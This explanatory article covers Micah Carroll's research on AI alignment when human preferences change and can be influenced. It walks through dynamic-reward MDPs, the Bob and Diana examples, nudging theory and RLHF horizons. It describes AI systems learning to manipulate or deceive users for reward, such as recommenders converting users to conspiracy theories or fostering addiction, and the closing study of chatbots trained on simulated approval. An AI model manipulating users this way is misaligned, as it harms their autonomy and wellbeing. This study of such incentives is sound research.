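# Micah Carroll on changing preferences and the foundations of AI alignment

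## Why does Micah Carroll say alignment cannot assume fixed preferences?

Micah Carroll is an AI safety researcher, formerly at UC Berkeley and now at OpenAI, who studies how to align AI with people whose preferences change. AI alignment aims to make AI systems act as people want, and its usual methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll argues that preferences change and that AI systems help change them, so "do what the person wants" is an incomplete instruction. Someone still has to decide which of the person's past, present or future preferences the system should serve.

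Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily, including by refusing any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells the assistant to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. It isn't clear what the assistant should do. The earlier Alice gave an instruction that covers this case, but the later Alice is the one asking and the one who will eat the meal.

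Now suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so training favors an assistant that soothes her, drops her original request and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did. But at the start, she might have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

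### Where the fixed reward function sits

Alignment researchers usually represent what a person wants by a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. Ordering Alice a salad might score 5 and ordering her a burger −2. Developers can't look these numbers up, so they estimate them from what people do, say or choose. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available estimation technique would return if applied to that person now. Applying it to the same person eighty years apart would almost certainly give different results.

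The estimates also reflect much besides preferences. Such a technique may infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose, or that someone who had sworn off donuts prefers to eat them. The paper therefore uses the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.

Reward functions usually appear inside a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and one reward function R. The AI's task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

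R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Here s₀ is the state at the first step, a₀ is the action the AI takes in that state, and H is the number of steps. Unlike the states and actions, R has no time index, so it scores every step by the same rule, whatever happens to the person along the way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning chatbots, trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a scoring function r to the comparisons. They assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). The rater therefore picks the higher-scoring answer more often than not, and does so more reliably as the gap in scores widens. This allows for noise in the rater's choices but assumes that r itself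 is fixed, so it doesn't account for a rater whose r has changed since last month, let alone one whose r changed because of the answer they were shown.

Russell, a co-author of the 2024 paper and one of Carroll's two doctoral advisers, has proposed a different approach called the assistance game. In this model, an AI tries to satisfy a person's reward function without knowing what it is, and learns about it from the person's behavior. Because the AI is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to ask and to accept correction. But the standard version assumes that the person has a reward function and that it stays the same throughout the game, so the AI is uncertain only about which one it is.

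A forum post about these games, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, uses heroin to illustrate the problem with that assumption. The game's designer has to choose some connection between reward and behavior, and could assume that a person wants heroin without knowing it. An AI built this way would treat an addiction as evidence of what the person had wanted all along. If the reward function cannot change, the AI can only interpret a change in the person as new information about what they already wanted.

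### Several answers, and a way to alter them

Carroll's argument has two halves, and either could hold without the other.

Preferences would change even if no AI had any effect on them. Alice might have gone back to fast food on her own. The question of what Alice wants would then have different correct answers at different times, and the assistant could not learn which one to act on by collecting more data about her. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the problem of combining different people's preferences, which social choice theorists have long studied.

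The other half is about influence. The comparison with combining votes no longer holds here, because the system that serves people's preferences can also change them. Carroll came to this through recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social media or video site shows next. Suppose a company trains one to maximize clicks over many weeks. What users see today affects what they like and click on tomorrow. Training reinforces whatever raises total clicks, whether that is finding what users enjoy or making them easier to please. The system can therefore learn to change users' preferences even if nobody at the company intends it and the system has no concept of manipulation.

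In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues treated preference shifts as something a designer could estimate in advance and penalize. They worked with simulated users, whose preferences the system had to infer from their history. In a March 2023 talk at Cambridge, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll presented recommender systems' incentive to manipulate users' beliefs, preferences or moods as a theoretical result. The abstract left open whether recommendations are enough to manipulate anyone and whether real systems would act on the incentive.

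Carroll and colleagues doubt that Alice has one true reward function that stayed fixed throughout, so that she always wanted to be healthy and the fast food was only a lapse. They also argue that such a function would not help much if it existed, because there are only two ways to find it. The first is to infer it from Alice's inconsistent behavior, which requires an accurate model of how she errs. Earlier theoretical work, which they cite, shows that learning people's biases from behavior is impossible in general. The second is to make Alice fully informed, impartial and calm, so that she would judge without error, but no one can do this. Philosophers have described such ideal observers, and one of them required omniscience.

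This reply makes the argument less dependent on philosophy than it first appears, because even a developer who believes in fixed underlying preferences still has to train on estimates that change. Part of the argument is therefore about measurement, which can improve. Carroll and colleagues accept that better approximations might one day make the gap between estimates and underlying preferences unimportant, but they see no compelling proposal for achieving this.

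### Why ignoring the change is still a choice

In the abstract for *What We Want Will Change! What Should We Optimize For?*, an October 2023 talk in the Talking Robotics seminar series, Carroll argued that neglecting the dynamics of people's objectives "makes an implicit (and often unfavourable) choice" among conflicting notions of the best behavior. On this view, a developer cannot stay neutral by leaving preference change out of a model, even if including it is hard.

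The source of the training data determines which of Alice's preferences the assistant serves. One developer might model Alice's wishes in the week she falls ill and train the assistant against that model from then on. This assistant will keep refusing her fast food, because her wishes from that week override any later ones. Another developer might train the assistant on Alice's rating of each evening's dinner. Her preferences that evening then count, even if the assistant helped change them, and it can get higher ratings by soothing her worries. Both developers might describe their work as "maximizing Alice's reward". Neither decided which Alice should have authority, but their assistants treat her differently.

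Carroll and colleagues find the same thing in deployed technology, such as recommenders that learn from clicks. Each click reflects the user's cognitive state at that moment, so adding up the clicks means judging each step by the user's state at the time, though the engineers may never have considered an alternative.

A critic could reply that Alice's cognitive state can be treated as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. Carroll and colleagues see two ways of reading this proposal. If it means scoring each step by Alice's cognitive state at that step, it is the same choice the recommender makes, with the same incentive to change her. If it means something else, it leaves open the original question of how the single function should weigh Alice's preferences in one cognitive state against her preferences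 in another. They also prove that an MDP can express any objective once someone has fixed it, provided that its states record enough of the history. The critic is therefore right that the problem can be written as an MDP, but this requires having already chosen an objective and doesn't help anyone choose it. To make that choice explicit, Carroll and colleagues use a different model, the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), in which the person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it.

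The paper compares leaving preference change out of the model to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a lender, for example, can make an automated decision fair by withholding race or sex from the system. This tends to fail because other inputs, such as a postcode, carry much of the same information, and a system that learns to predict well will use them. Similarly, the way users change is part of the environment that a recommender must implicitly model to score well, and it stays in the data even when the designer leaves it out of the equations. Carroll and colleagues expect most systems that people train and use to affect preferences, whether or not anyone intends it.

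The parallel holds up to a point. An auditor who suspects a lender of unfairness can obtain the missing attribute and compare approval rates between groups. If the suspicion is instead that an assistant has changed Alice, the auditor may be able to measure the change, but would then have to judge whether it was bad, which the designer hoped to avoid.

Carroll's 2023 abstract adds a more practical concern, that a system that does not model changing objectives may also be worse at inferring what people intend and predicting what they will do next. If so, even a developer with no interest in the ethics has less reason to assume fixed preferences.

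### From "ill-posed" to a milder wording

Carroll studied statistics at Berkeley, graduating in 2019, and was a research intern at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI before starting a doctorate there with Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. Carroll's early work was mostly about getting AI systems to cooperate with people. On a personal website from the fifth year of the doctorate, Carroll names Overcooked-AI, a benchmark for human-AI collaboration, as probably the best-known result. *Micah Carroll*, a 2022 profile by the science outreach group Wonderfest, already listed measuring how recommenders manipulate preferences as a past project.

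Carroll made the general claim about alignment later. The abstract of the Cambridge talk in March 2023 discusses only recommender systems. By October 2023, Carroll was saying that the problem of assisting people "becomes ill-posed" when their objectives change, because changing objectives yield several conflicting notions of optimal behavior. In mathematics, an ill-posed problem is roughly one whose statement does not determine a single well-behaved answer. For a University of Maryland talk on 30 April 2024, Carroll extended the term to the current alignment paradigm, because it does not determine which self an AI should serve or which kinds of influence are acceptable.

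Carroll and colleagues also called the paradigm ill-posed in early versions of their joint paper, and the word remains in the abstract on the poster page of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the paper appeared in July 2024. In the abstract published in the proceedings, they instead write that assuming static preferences "may undermine the soundness of existing alignment techniques". The substance changed less than the tone, since they still conclude in the published paper that the current paradigm leaves fundamental questions underdetermined. But because the final abstract omits "ill-posed", the word is best read as Carroll's own summary.

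After that paper, Carroll turned from theory to experiment. In a short talk that October, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described what happened when a team trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. According to *Micah Carroll*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Carroll is on OpenAI's safety team and on leave from the Berkeley doctorate. The profile lists Carroll's interests as deception by AI systems, the oversight of systems whose work people cannot easily check, and how well people can monitor what such systems do.

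Carroll was still publishing from OpenAI in the summer of 2026, as a co-author with Williams, Sheahan and eight others on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, regenerate the next response with a new model, and use the results to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. The 2024 paper remains the main statement of Carroll's argument about changing preferences.

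## Which of a person's selves should an AI serve, and when is influence wrong?

The DR-MDP gives each of a person's cognitive states its own reward function, so it can represent a conflict like the one between the earlier and the later Alice. Carroll and colleagues use it to show that two cases can be mathematically identical even though many people would want the AI to act differently in them.

### The model

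A DR-MDP has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. As in an MDP, S is the set of states of the outside world and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can reach. Each cognitive state θ has a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in θ would give the AI for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action. Because θ_{t+1} depends on a_t, the AI can change the person's cognitive state.

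Each reward function also covers situations in which the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober person, for example, can have a firm view about whether a friend should give them the car keys later that night, when they are drunk.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected total score by that one standard:

E_π[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)]

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every θ in Θ. The reward functions can differ without causing ambiguity, as long as at least one policy is optimal under all of them.

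To say that an AI influenced someone, one also has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy π with the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI does nothing at every step. Write ξ^θ = (θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}) for the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. Then π influences the person's reward function if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

that is, if it changes the probabilities of those sequences. An objective creates an influence incentive if this holds for every policy that is optimal for the objective.

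By this definition, a good math tutor and a con artist both influence people. The definition also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is often unclear. For a recommender system, doing nothing could mean showing random items, showing the newest items first, or having no platform at all. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

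### Bob and Diana

Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step ("influenced Bob"). If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step ("natural Bob"), even if he had been a conspiracy theorist before. Natural Bob never wants to see this material, including at times when he would enjoy it. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, including at times when he would have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues chose scores that a person in each state might plausibly give if asked:

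| Whose standard | Doing nothing, per step | Influencing, per step | Doing nothing for H steps | Influencing for H steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 | +10H | −100H |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 | −100H | +100H |

No policy is best by both natural Bob's and influenced Bob's standards, even if it mixes the two actions. If the system influences Bob at k of the H steps, the total is 10H − 110k by natural Bob's standard and 200k − 100H by influenced Bob's. The first is highest when k = 0 and the second when k = H. Splitting the steps evenly gives −45H by natural Bob's standard and 0 by influenced Bob's.

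Most people will probably side with natural Bob. An obvious reason is that influenced Bob holds his opinion only because the system gave it to him, so it shouldn't count in the system's favor.

Diana is tired and doomscrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores doing nothing at +10 and a nudge at −100. Energized Diana scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at +100. Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then. The scores and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, and only the labels differ. But here many people would side with the self that the AI brings about, because energized Diana is closer to who Diana wants to be. Energized Diana also holds her opinion because of the AI, so anyone who dismisses influenced Bob's opinion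 for that reason would have to dismiss hers too.

Carroll and colleagues are more cautious about Diana than this contrast suggests. They note that she may have every right to be left in peace and that nudging her could be paternalistic. In grading each example's behavior, they mark nudging her as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable.

Suppose, though, that the AI should follow natural Bob and energized Diana. Let U(ξ) be an objective, a rule that scores each complete history ξ of states, cognitive states and actions. If U depends only on the scores and transitions, it ranks the policies in the same order in both cases. An AI that maximizes it will therefore get at least one case wrong, by converting Bob or by leaving Diana on the couch. Influence might be manipulation in Bob's case and welcome help in Diana's, and doing nothing might respect his autonomy but neglect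 her, yet the mathematics is the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues call this unidentifiability.

A designer could write one objective for Bob and another for Diana, but the designer would then be making the judgment in each case. This approach also works only for small examples. A social media feed may affect a user's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties, and nobody can write a separate objective for every change it might cause.

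A natural objection is that the model omits relevant facts, such as whether the theories are false or whether Diana hired the trainer for exactly this purpose. Carroll and colleagues agree that the result depends partly on an incomplete description. They reply that in practice it will be very hard to represent everything that matters and elicit it from people, so developers could easily learn the same scores for two cases that call for opposite treatment. That seems right, but it makes the claim more modest. The example shows that the kinds of scores and transitions developers now learn are not enough, but a richer description might still be. Even then, someone would have to decide that Diana's hiring the trainer counts for more than her wanting to be left alone.

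### Three attempts to settle it

Calling one of Bob's reward functions true and the other a distortion doesn't settle which self the AI should serve. A true reward function would be hard to find, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it would already have to contain the correct trade-off between Bob's selves, which is the thing in question. The two standards also conflict even though their model assumes that the AI knows every reward function Bob could have and exactly how its actions would change him.

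The proposal to put the cognitive state into the state of an ordinary MDP doesn't resolve Bob's case either. The MDP would have a single reward, R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}). When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he begins the step as natural Bob, who scores it −100, and ends it as influenced Bob, who scores it +100. The formula includes both cognitive states but doesn't determine which score to use. Using the score from θ_t, the obvious choice, leaves out what Bob thinks about steps at which he is in some other state, such as natural Bob's horror at becoming a contented conspiracy theorist.

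In Theorem 2, Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can express any objective U(ξ). Their proof constructs an MDP in which each state records the whole history so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t), and each action extends the record. The reward is zero until the last step, when the AI receives U(ξ) for the completed history. The expected total reward in the new MDP therefore equals the expected value of U in the original model, and the same policies are optimal in both. The theorem doesn't determine which U to choose. One engineer could set U to natural Bob's total and another could set it to influenced Bob's. Each would have a valid MDP with one fixed reward function, but their systems would do opposite things.

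The boldest reply is to accept the conversion. On this view, only Bob's satisfaction at each moment matters, so the AI should add up the scores he gives at the time. Over ten steps, doing nothing totals 10 × 10 = 100, while converting him at the first step and keeping him converted totals −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The argument concludes that, if these numbers are right, Bob should become a conspiracy theorist and our discomfort is just prejudice against his new tastes.

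This requires two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute. One is that a person's good over time is the sum of how things go at each moment. Carroll and colleagues adopt a version of this, since all the objectives they compare use sums. The other is that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob, on which they try to stay neutral. Even if the points were comparable in principle, the estimates would have to be good enough to support the comparison, and estimates based on people's reports may not be. For example, natural Bob could block the conversion by scoring the first exposure below −800. Influenced Bob could then restore the incentive by doubling his score to +200 a step, and the two could continue this way indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

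A committed defender could answer that strategic reports are a problem for surveys, and that satisfaction itself would still be the right thing to add up if anyone could measure it. But Carroll and colleagues report that maximizing the sum of scores as they occur can conflict with a policy that every one of a person's reward functions ranks best. Suppose all the reward functions rate action A above action B, but in one cognitive state the person gives everything about a hundred more points. If B leads to that state, an AI maximizing the sum will choose B first, though every one of the person's selves thinks A is better. Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the defender's view, only that they see no way to establish it except by assuming it.

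### Asking the person before and after

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote about this choice in the 1980s. As Carroll and colleagues describe his work, he considered whether people could evaluate their whole lives from no particular time, and concluded that in practice they can't, because every evaluation happens at some time. He also discussed a "present-aim theory", on which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. An AI applying this theory would protect Bob while he is natural Bob, but would recommend more conspiracy theories to him once he is influenced Bob.

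Later philosophers looked for a test that someone else could apply when deciding whether to steer a person. Much of this work concerns nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Carroll and colleagues credit this test to the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein, but *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) traces it to an earlier book by Thaler and Sunstein and presents Paul and Sunstein as raising a problem for it. People usually judge a nudge afterwards, when it may already have changed what they value. Influenced Bob, for example, would say that he is better off. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein 2025) concludes that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people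 might be happy with their choice either way.

The obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the influence. This protects Bob, since natural Bob objects, though it also stops the trainer from nudging tired Diana. Pettigrew finds that this requirement fails. For example, someone deciding whether to adopt might value life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120, but after adopting would value them at 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge toward adoption meets the requirement. But it leads from a life they would have valued at 120 to one they value at 12.

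Pettigrew keeps the before-and-after form but has the person use "global" utility instead of "local" utility. A local utility is how much someone values a whole life at one moment. A global utility is a weighted average of the local utilities of all the selves in that life, and Pettigrew argues that people should use it to make decisions. If the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4, adopting is worth 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99. Remaining child-free is worth 120, so the nudge is now illegitimate.

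This test can be more permissive than requiring the person's approval both before and after the change. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a person now values being child-free at 12 and being a parent at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, adopting is worth 38 and remaining child-free 12, so a government may nudge this person toward adopting even though they currently prefer to be child-free. Carroll and colleagues offer unambiguous desirability as a generalization of Pettigrew's test, but it would not allow this nudge if each self's reward function matched its local utility.

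We can apply the same method to Bob by treating the totals in the table as his local utilities. Let w be the weight he gives to his influenced self. A history in which the system always influences him is then worth (200w − 100)H. If the system does nothing, only natural Bob exists, and the history is worth 10H. Always influencing him is therefore worth more only if w is above 0.55. The threshold is the same for Diana, so the method can distinguish the two cases only if she and Bob choose different weights. Diana might give most of the weight to her energized self, while Bob might give very little to the conspiracy theorist he would become. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent.

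The DR-MDP lacks weights of this kind. Pettigrew accepts that these weights are difficult to discover and that many people haven't set any. For those people, Pettigrew would permit a nudge only with strong evidence that they would have set weights that favor it. Otherwise a government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which is an abuse of power even if they endorse the result. Pettigrew suggests that this may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life, which could presumably include a company whose assistant advises millions of people. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory is significant progress but see gaps in it. Someone who sets new weights at every decision may make plans and then abandon them. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the utilities, since natural Bob's −100 may already include how little he cares about being happy as a conspiracy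 theorist.

### What makes influence manipulative

Approval tests depend on the outcome, but how the AI changed the person also seems to matter. A year before the DR-MDP paper, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* what it would mean for an AI to manipulate someone when its designers don't intend it to. Drawing on earlier definitions, they identified four aspects of manipulation.

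The first aspect of manipulation is incentive, which exists when the behavior raises the system's reward in training. The second is intent. Carroll and his coauthors attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective, and they say this implies nothing about a mind or moral status. Intent separates a system that reliably acts on an incentive from one that did something manipulative by chance while exploring. The third aspect is covertness, the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and the fourth is harm.

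Of these, covertness best distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Bob probably doesn't know how his feed is influencing him, so his case looks like manipulation. Diana knows she has a trainer but doesn't assent when she is tired, though it seems too strong to call a reminder to work out coercion. The paper also cites a narrower account, in which coercion leaves the target only one acceptable option, and a reminder doesn't do that. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define manipulation, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

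Judging whether influence is harmful again requires a baseline. If the baseline is how the person was at the start, every significant change counts as harm, including learning something from the news. If it is how the person would have changed without the system, the designer has to accept that change as the standard, even if the person would have become more polarized. Some researchers avoid choosing a baseline by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that condemns software that chooses math exercises to improve students' understanding. Carroll and colleagues conclude that deciding which influence is acceptable in realistic settings will be politically fraught.

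Manipulation is hard to measure even when people agree on how to define it. Researchers can study deployed or toy systems, with real or simulated users, and each combination has weaknesses. Companies have little reason to give outsiders access to systems that might turn out to be manipulative. Experiments that manipulate real people raise ethical problems, and the effects may take longer to appear than a laboratory study lasts. Simulated users avoid these problems, but their preferences change only in the ways the researchers programmed. Asking people whether a system changed them may prompt them to say yes.

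Some of this work has since moved to real conversations. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds on a finding by Shen and colleagues that AI agents with hidden incentives can measurably change users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. It uses the size of that change to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter it. But a change in belief isn't enough to show manipulation, since a good adviser changes people's beliefs too. The agents' influence counts as manipulation in these experiments because the researchers gave them an objective that users couldn't see.

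### Wanting to change

People often have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting one. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses meta-preferences, including preferences about how one's preferences change, in a framework that separates permissible change from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders should learn users' meta-preferences. It adds that preventing all preference change would be a mistake, because users often consent to such change.

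Carroll and colleagues give a concrete example of this idea in their 2023 manipulation paper. Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This bases the judgment on what users say they want, but Carroll and colleagues point out that some users' answers will conflict with the platform's business interests, and that some meta-preferences may be unethical to respect.

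A DR-MDP cannot directly represent such preferences. Its reward functions score the AI's actions, so a wish to become a different sort of person appears only indirectly, when influence happens to be optimal by the person's current standard. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest letting reward functions also score the change from one reward function to another. Energized Diana could then say that she wants to be someone who likes exercise, and tired Diana might agree while still hating the nudge. Bob's case would differ because natural Bob objects both to the conspiracy theories and to becoming someone who likes them.

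Meta-preferences can change too, however. The economist David George, whose theory of welfare relies on them, replied that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and that one can still judge whether a person is better off as long as both levels don't change together. But both might change for Bob, who could come to like conspiracy theories and also be glad that he does. Asking him what he wants to want would then give the same answer as asking him what he wants.

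## What does preference change imply for training on human feedback?

In RLHF, which of a person's selves the model is trained to serve depends on when people give their ratings and how much of the future the training objective covers. There is no step in which a developer decides this. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues match common training setups to objectives for a DR-MDP. They call the matches informal and admit that one depends on a strained reading.

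### Who is doing the rating

Raters in standard RLHF compare answers only after reading them. By then each answer has already had its effect, so a flattered reader judges the flattering answer. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, an objective that scores every step by the person's reward function at the end:

R_{θ_H}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_{θ_H}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

The steps here are tokens, the words or parts of words that the model produces one at a time. On this reading, every token can change how the rater will judge the answer. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is "somewhat stretching" the idea of preference change. They also have to assume that raters return to the same cognitive state before each new answer. Final reward fits more naturally when a user rates a whole conversation with a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end, since a long conversation can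 change the user more.

If a step is a whole turn of the conversation, the same RLHF run resembles a one-step objective, because training counts only the reward for the next response and ignores later turns. Developers could also have users rate each response as it arrives and train the model to maximize the total rating over the conversation. That resembles real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's reward function at that step, as a recommender does when it adds up clicks. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not know of this being common practice for chatbots.

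In Bob's case, the choice between real-time and final reward changes how many steps it takes for influence to score higher than doing nothing. Natural Bob gives −100 to a step that shows him conspiracy theories and +10 to one that doesn't, while influenced Bob gives +100 and −100. Under real-time reward, natural Bob scores the first exposure and influenced Bob scores the other H − 1 steps, so constant influence totals −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200. Doing nothing totals 10H. Doing nothing therefore scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but constant influence scores higher over three, by 100 to 30. Under final reward, influenced Bob also scores the step that converted him, so influence scores higher after a single step, by 100 to 10.

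| Feedback | Closest objective | Always influencing natural Bob | Doing nothing | When influence wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rating after reading, with tokens as steps, or one rating at the end of a conversation | Final reward | 100H | 10H | From one step on |
| A rating of each response, one turn at a time | One-step objective | −100 | 10 | Never |
| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down at every turn, added up over the conversation | Real-time reward | 100H − 200 | 10H | From three steps on |

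The one-step objective seems to protect Bob, but only if he judges the response by the preferences he had before reading it. Carroll and colleagues note that a rating of a single turn could reflect the person's cognitive state either before or after the response. If it reflects the state afterwards, the objective is final reward with H = 1, which again rewards converting Bob.

All of these matches rest on three assumptions: the information available to the model reveals the cognitive state of the person giving feedback, people in the same cognitive state change in the same way, and training covers the situations and cognitive states that the model will encounter after release. The first assumption is plausible for users who rate their own conversations. It is less plausible for paid raters, who often judge conversations that they took no part in and that contain little about them. In those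 cases, any direct incentive is to influence the rater rather than the user.

Without these assumptions, the learned reward function blends the judgments of many people in many cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues expect this blend to create influence incentives too, since it would balance a person's selves correctly only by luck. They therefore think their matches probably make current methods look better than they are, though they don't prove this judgment about messy cases.

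### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts in training. Real-time reward favors converting Bob only when the horizon is at least three steps, so an obvious remedy is to train with a horizon of one or two. Some earlier researchers advised short horizons to avoid influence incentives, while others described influence that is rewarded within a single step, or that is no longer rewarded when the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that the horizon affects influence incentives in several ways at once.

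The training horizon limits what the AI can do. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an AI trained over five can't carry out the whole plan during training. The horizon also determines whether influencing the user increases total reward. The system can convert Bob in one step, but it needs more time to make up for the reward of −100 that natural Bob gives the first exposure. Both effects favor short horizons.

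The third effect works the other way, because a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does later. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which gets a better response than ordinary news at first but leaves users disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, and a disillusioned user scores everything at 1. An AI that looks one step ahead picks clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait totals 8 + 1 = 9, because the user is disillusioned by the second step, while showing news twice totals 10, so an AI that looks two steps ahead starts with news.

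Even then, if an AI plans with a known end to the interaction, its best choice for its score at the last step is clickbait, because there are no later scores to lower. An AI that replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, never plans for a last step, so it keeps serving news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Theorem 1 in the paper formalizes the case against long horizons. It applies to a deterministic environment in which a person has two possible cognitive states and one particular action permanently moves them from the first to the second. Let r₁ be the long-run average real-time reward per step that some policy earns after the change, and r₀ the best long-run average of any policy that never causes the change. If r₁ exceeds r₀ by more than some positive ε, every policy that maximizes real-time reward over a sufficiently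 long horizon will change the person.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that takes the shortest route to the influencing action and then collects the higher reward. The route takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along it is fixed, while the gain from the higher reward grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he becomes his natural self again whenever the system stops, but the same reasoning explains why converting him yields more reward.

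The theorem describes the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it. It also applies to welcome changes. For example, a tutor satisfies its condition if the student comes to love mathematics and then scores every lesson higher.

A designer who tunes the horizon therefore faces a trade-off that depends on the application. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which influence is impossible over one step, possible but not optimal over two to five, optimal over six to fifteen, and no longer optimal from sixteen on. In practice, a system can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. A company that lengthens a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it optimal to foster addiction, which takes longer to produce reward.

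A system can also optimize over a longer horizon than its design suggests. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, based on a prediction of how long the user would keep watching in that session. Suppose a company deploys such a system, records what happens, updates the predictions and repeats. Carroll and colleagues show that this amounts to policy iteration, a standard procedure for finding the best long-term policy. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, the system would eventually reach that policy, even though it chooses only one recommendation at a time.

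### Training chatbots to please simulated users

Carroll next tested whether training on users' approval produces manipulation in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from users simulated by other language models. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Williams worked on the project in a research group that Carroll mentored in the summer of 2024, according to MATS's *Marcus Williams*.

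They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had it respond in about 128,000 generated situations of four kinds. In the first, therapy, users described a problem such as gambling or drug use and wanted encouragement to continue. In the second, booking, users asked for a ticket or a table, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions. Each conversation lasted one or two turns.

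A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for the undecided users, because Llama wasn't realistic enough. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labeled good or bad, without paired comparisons. They repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

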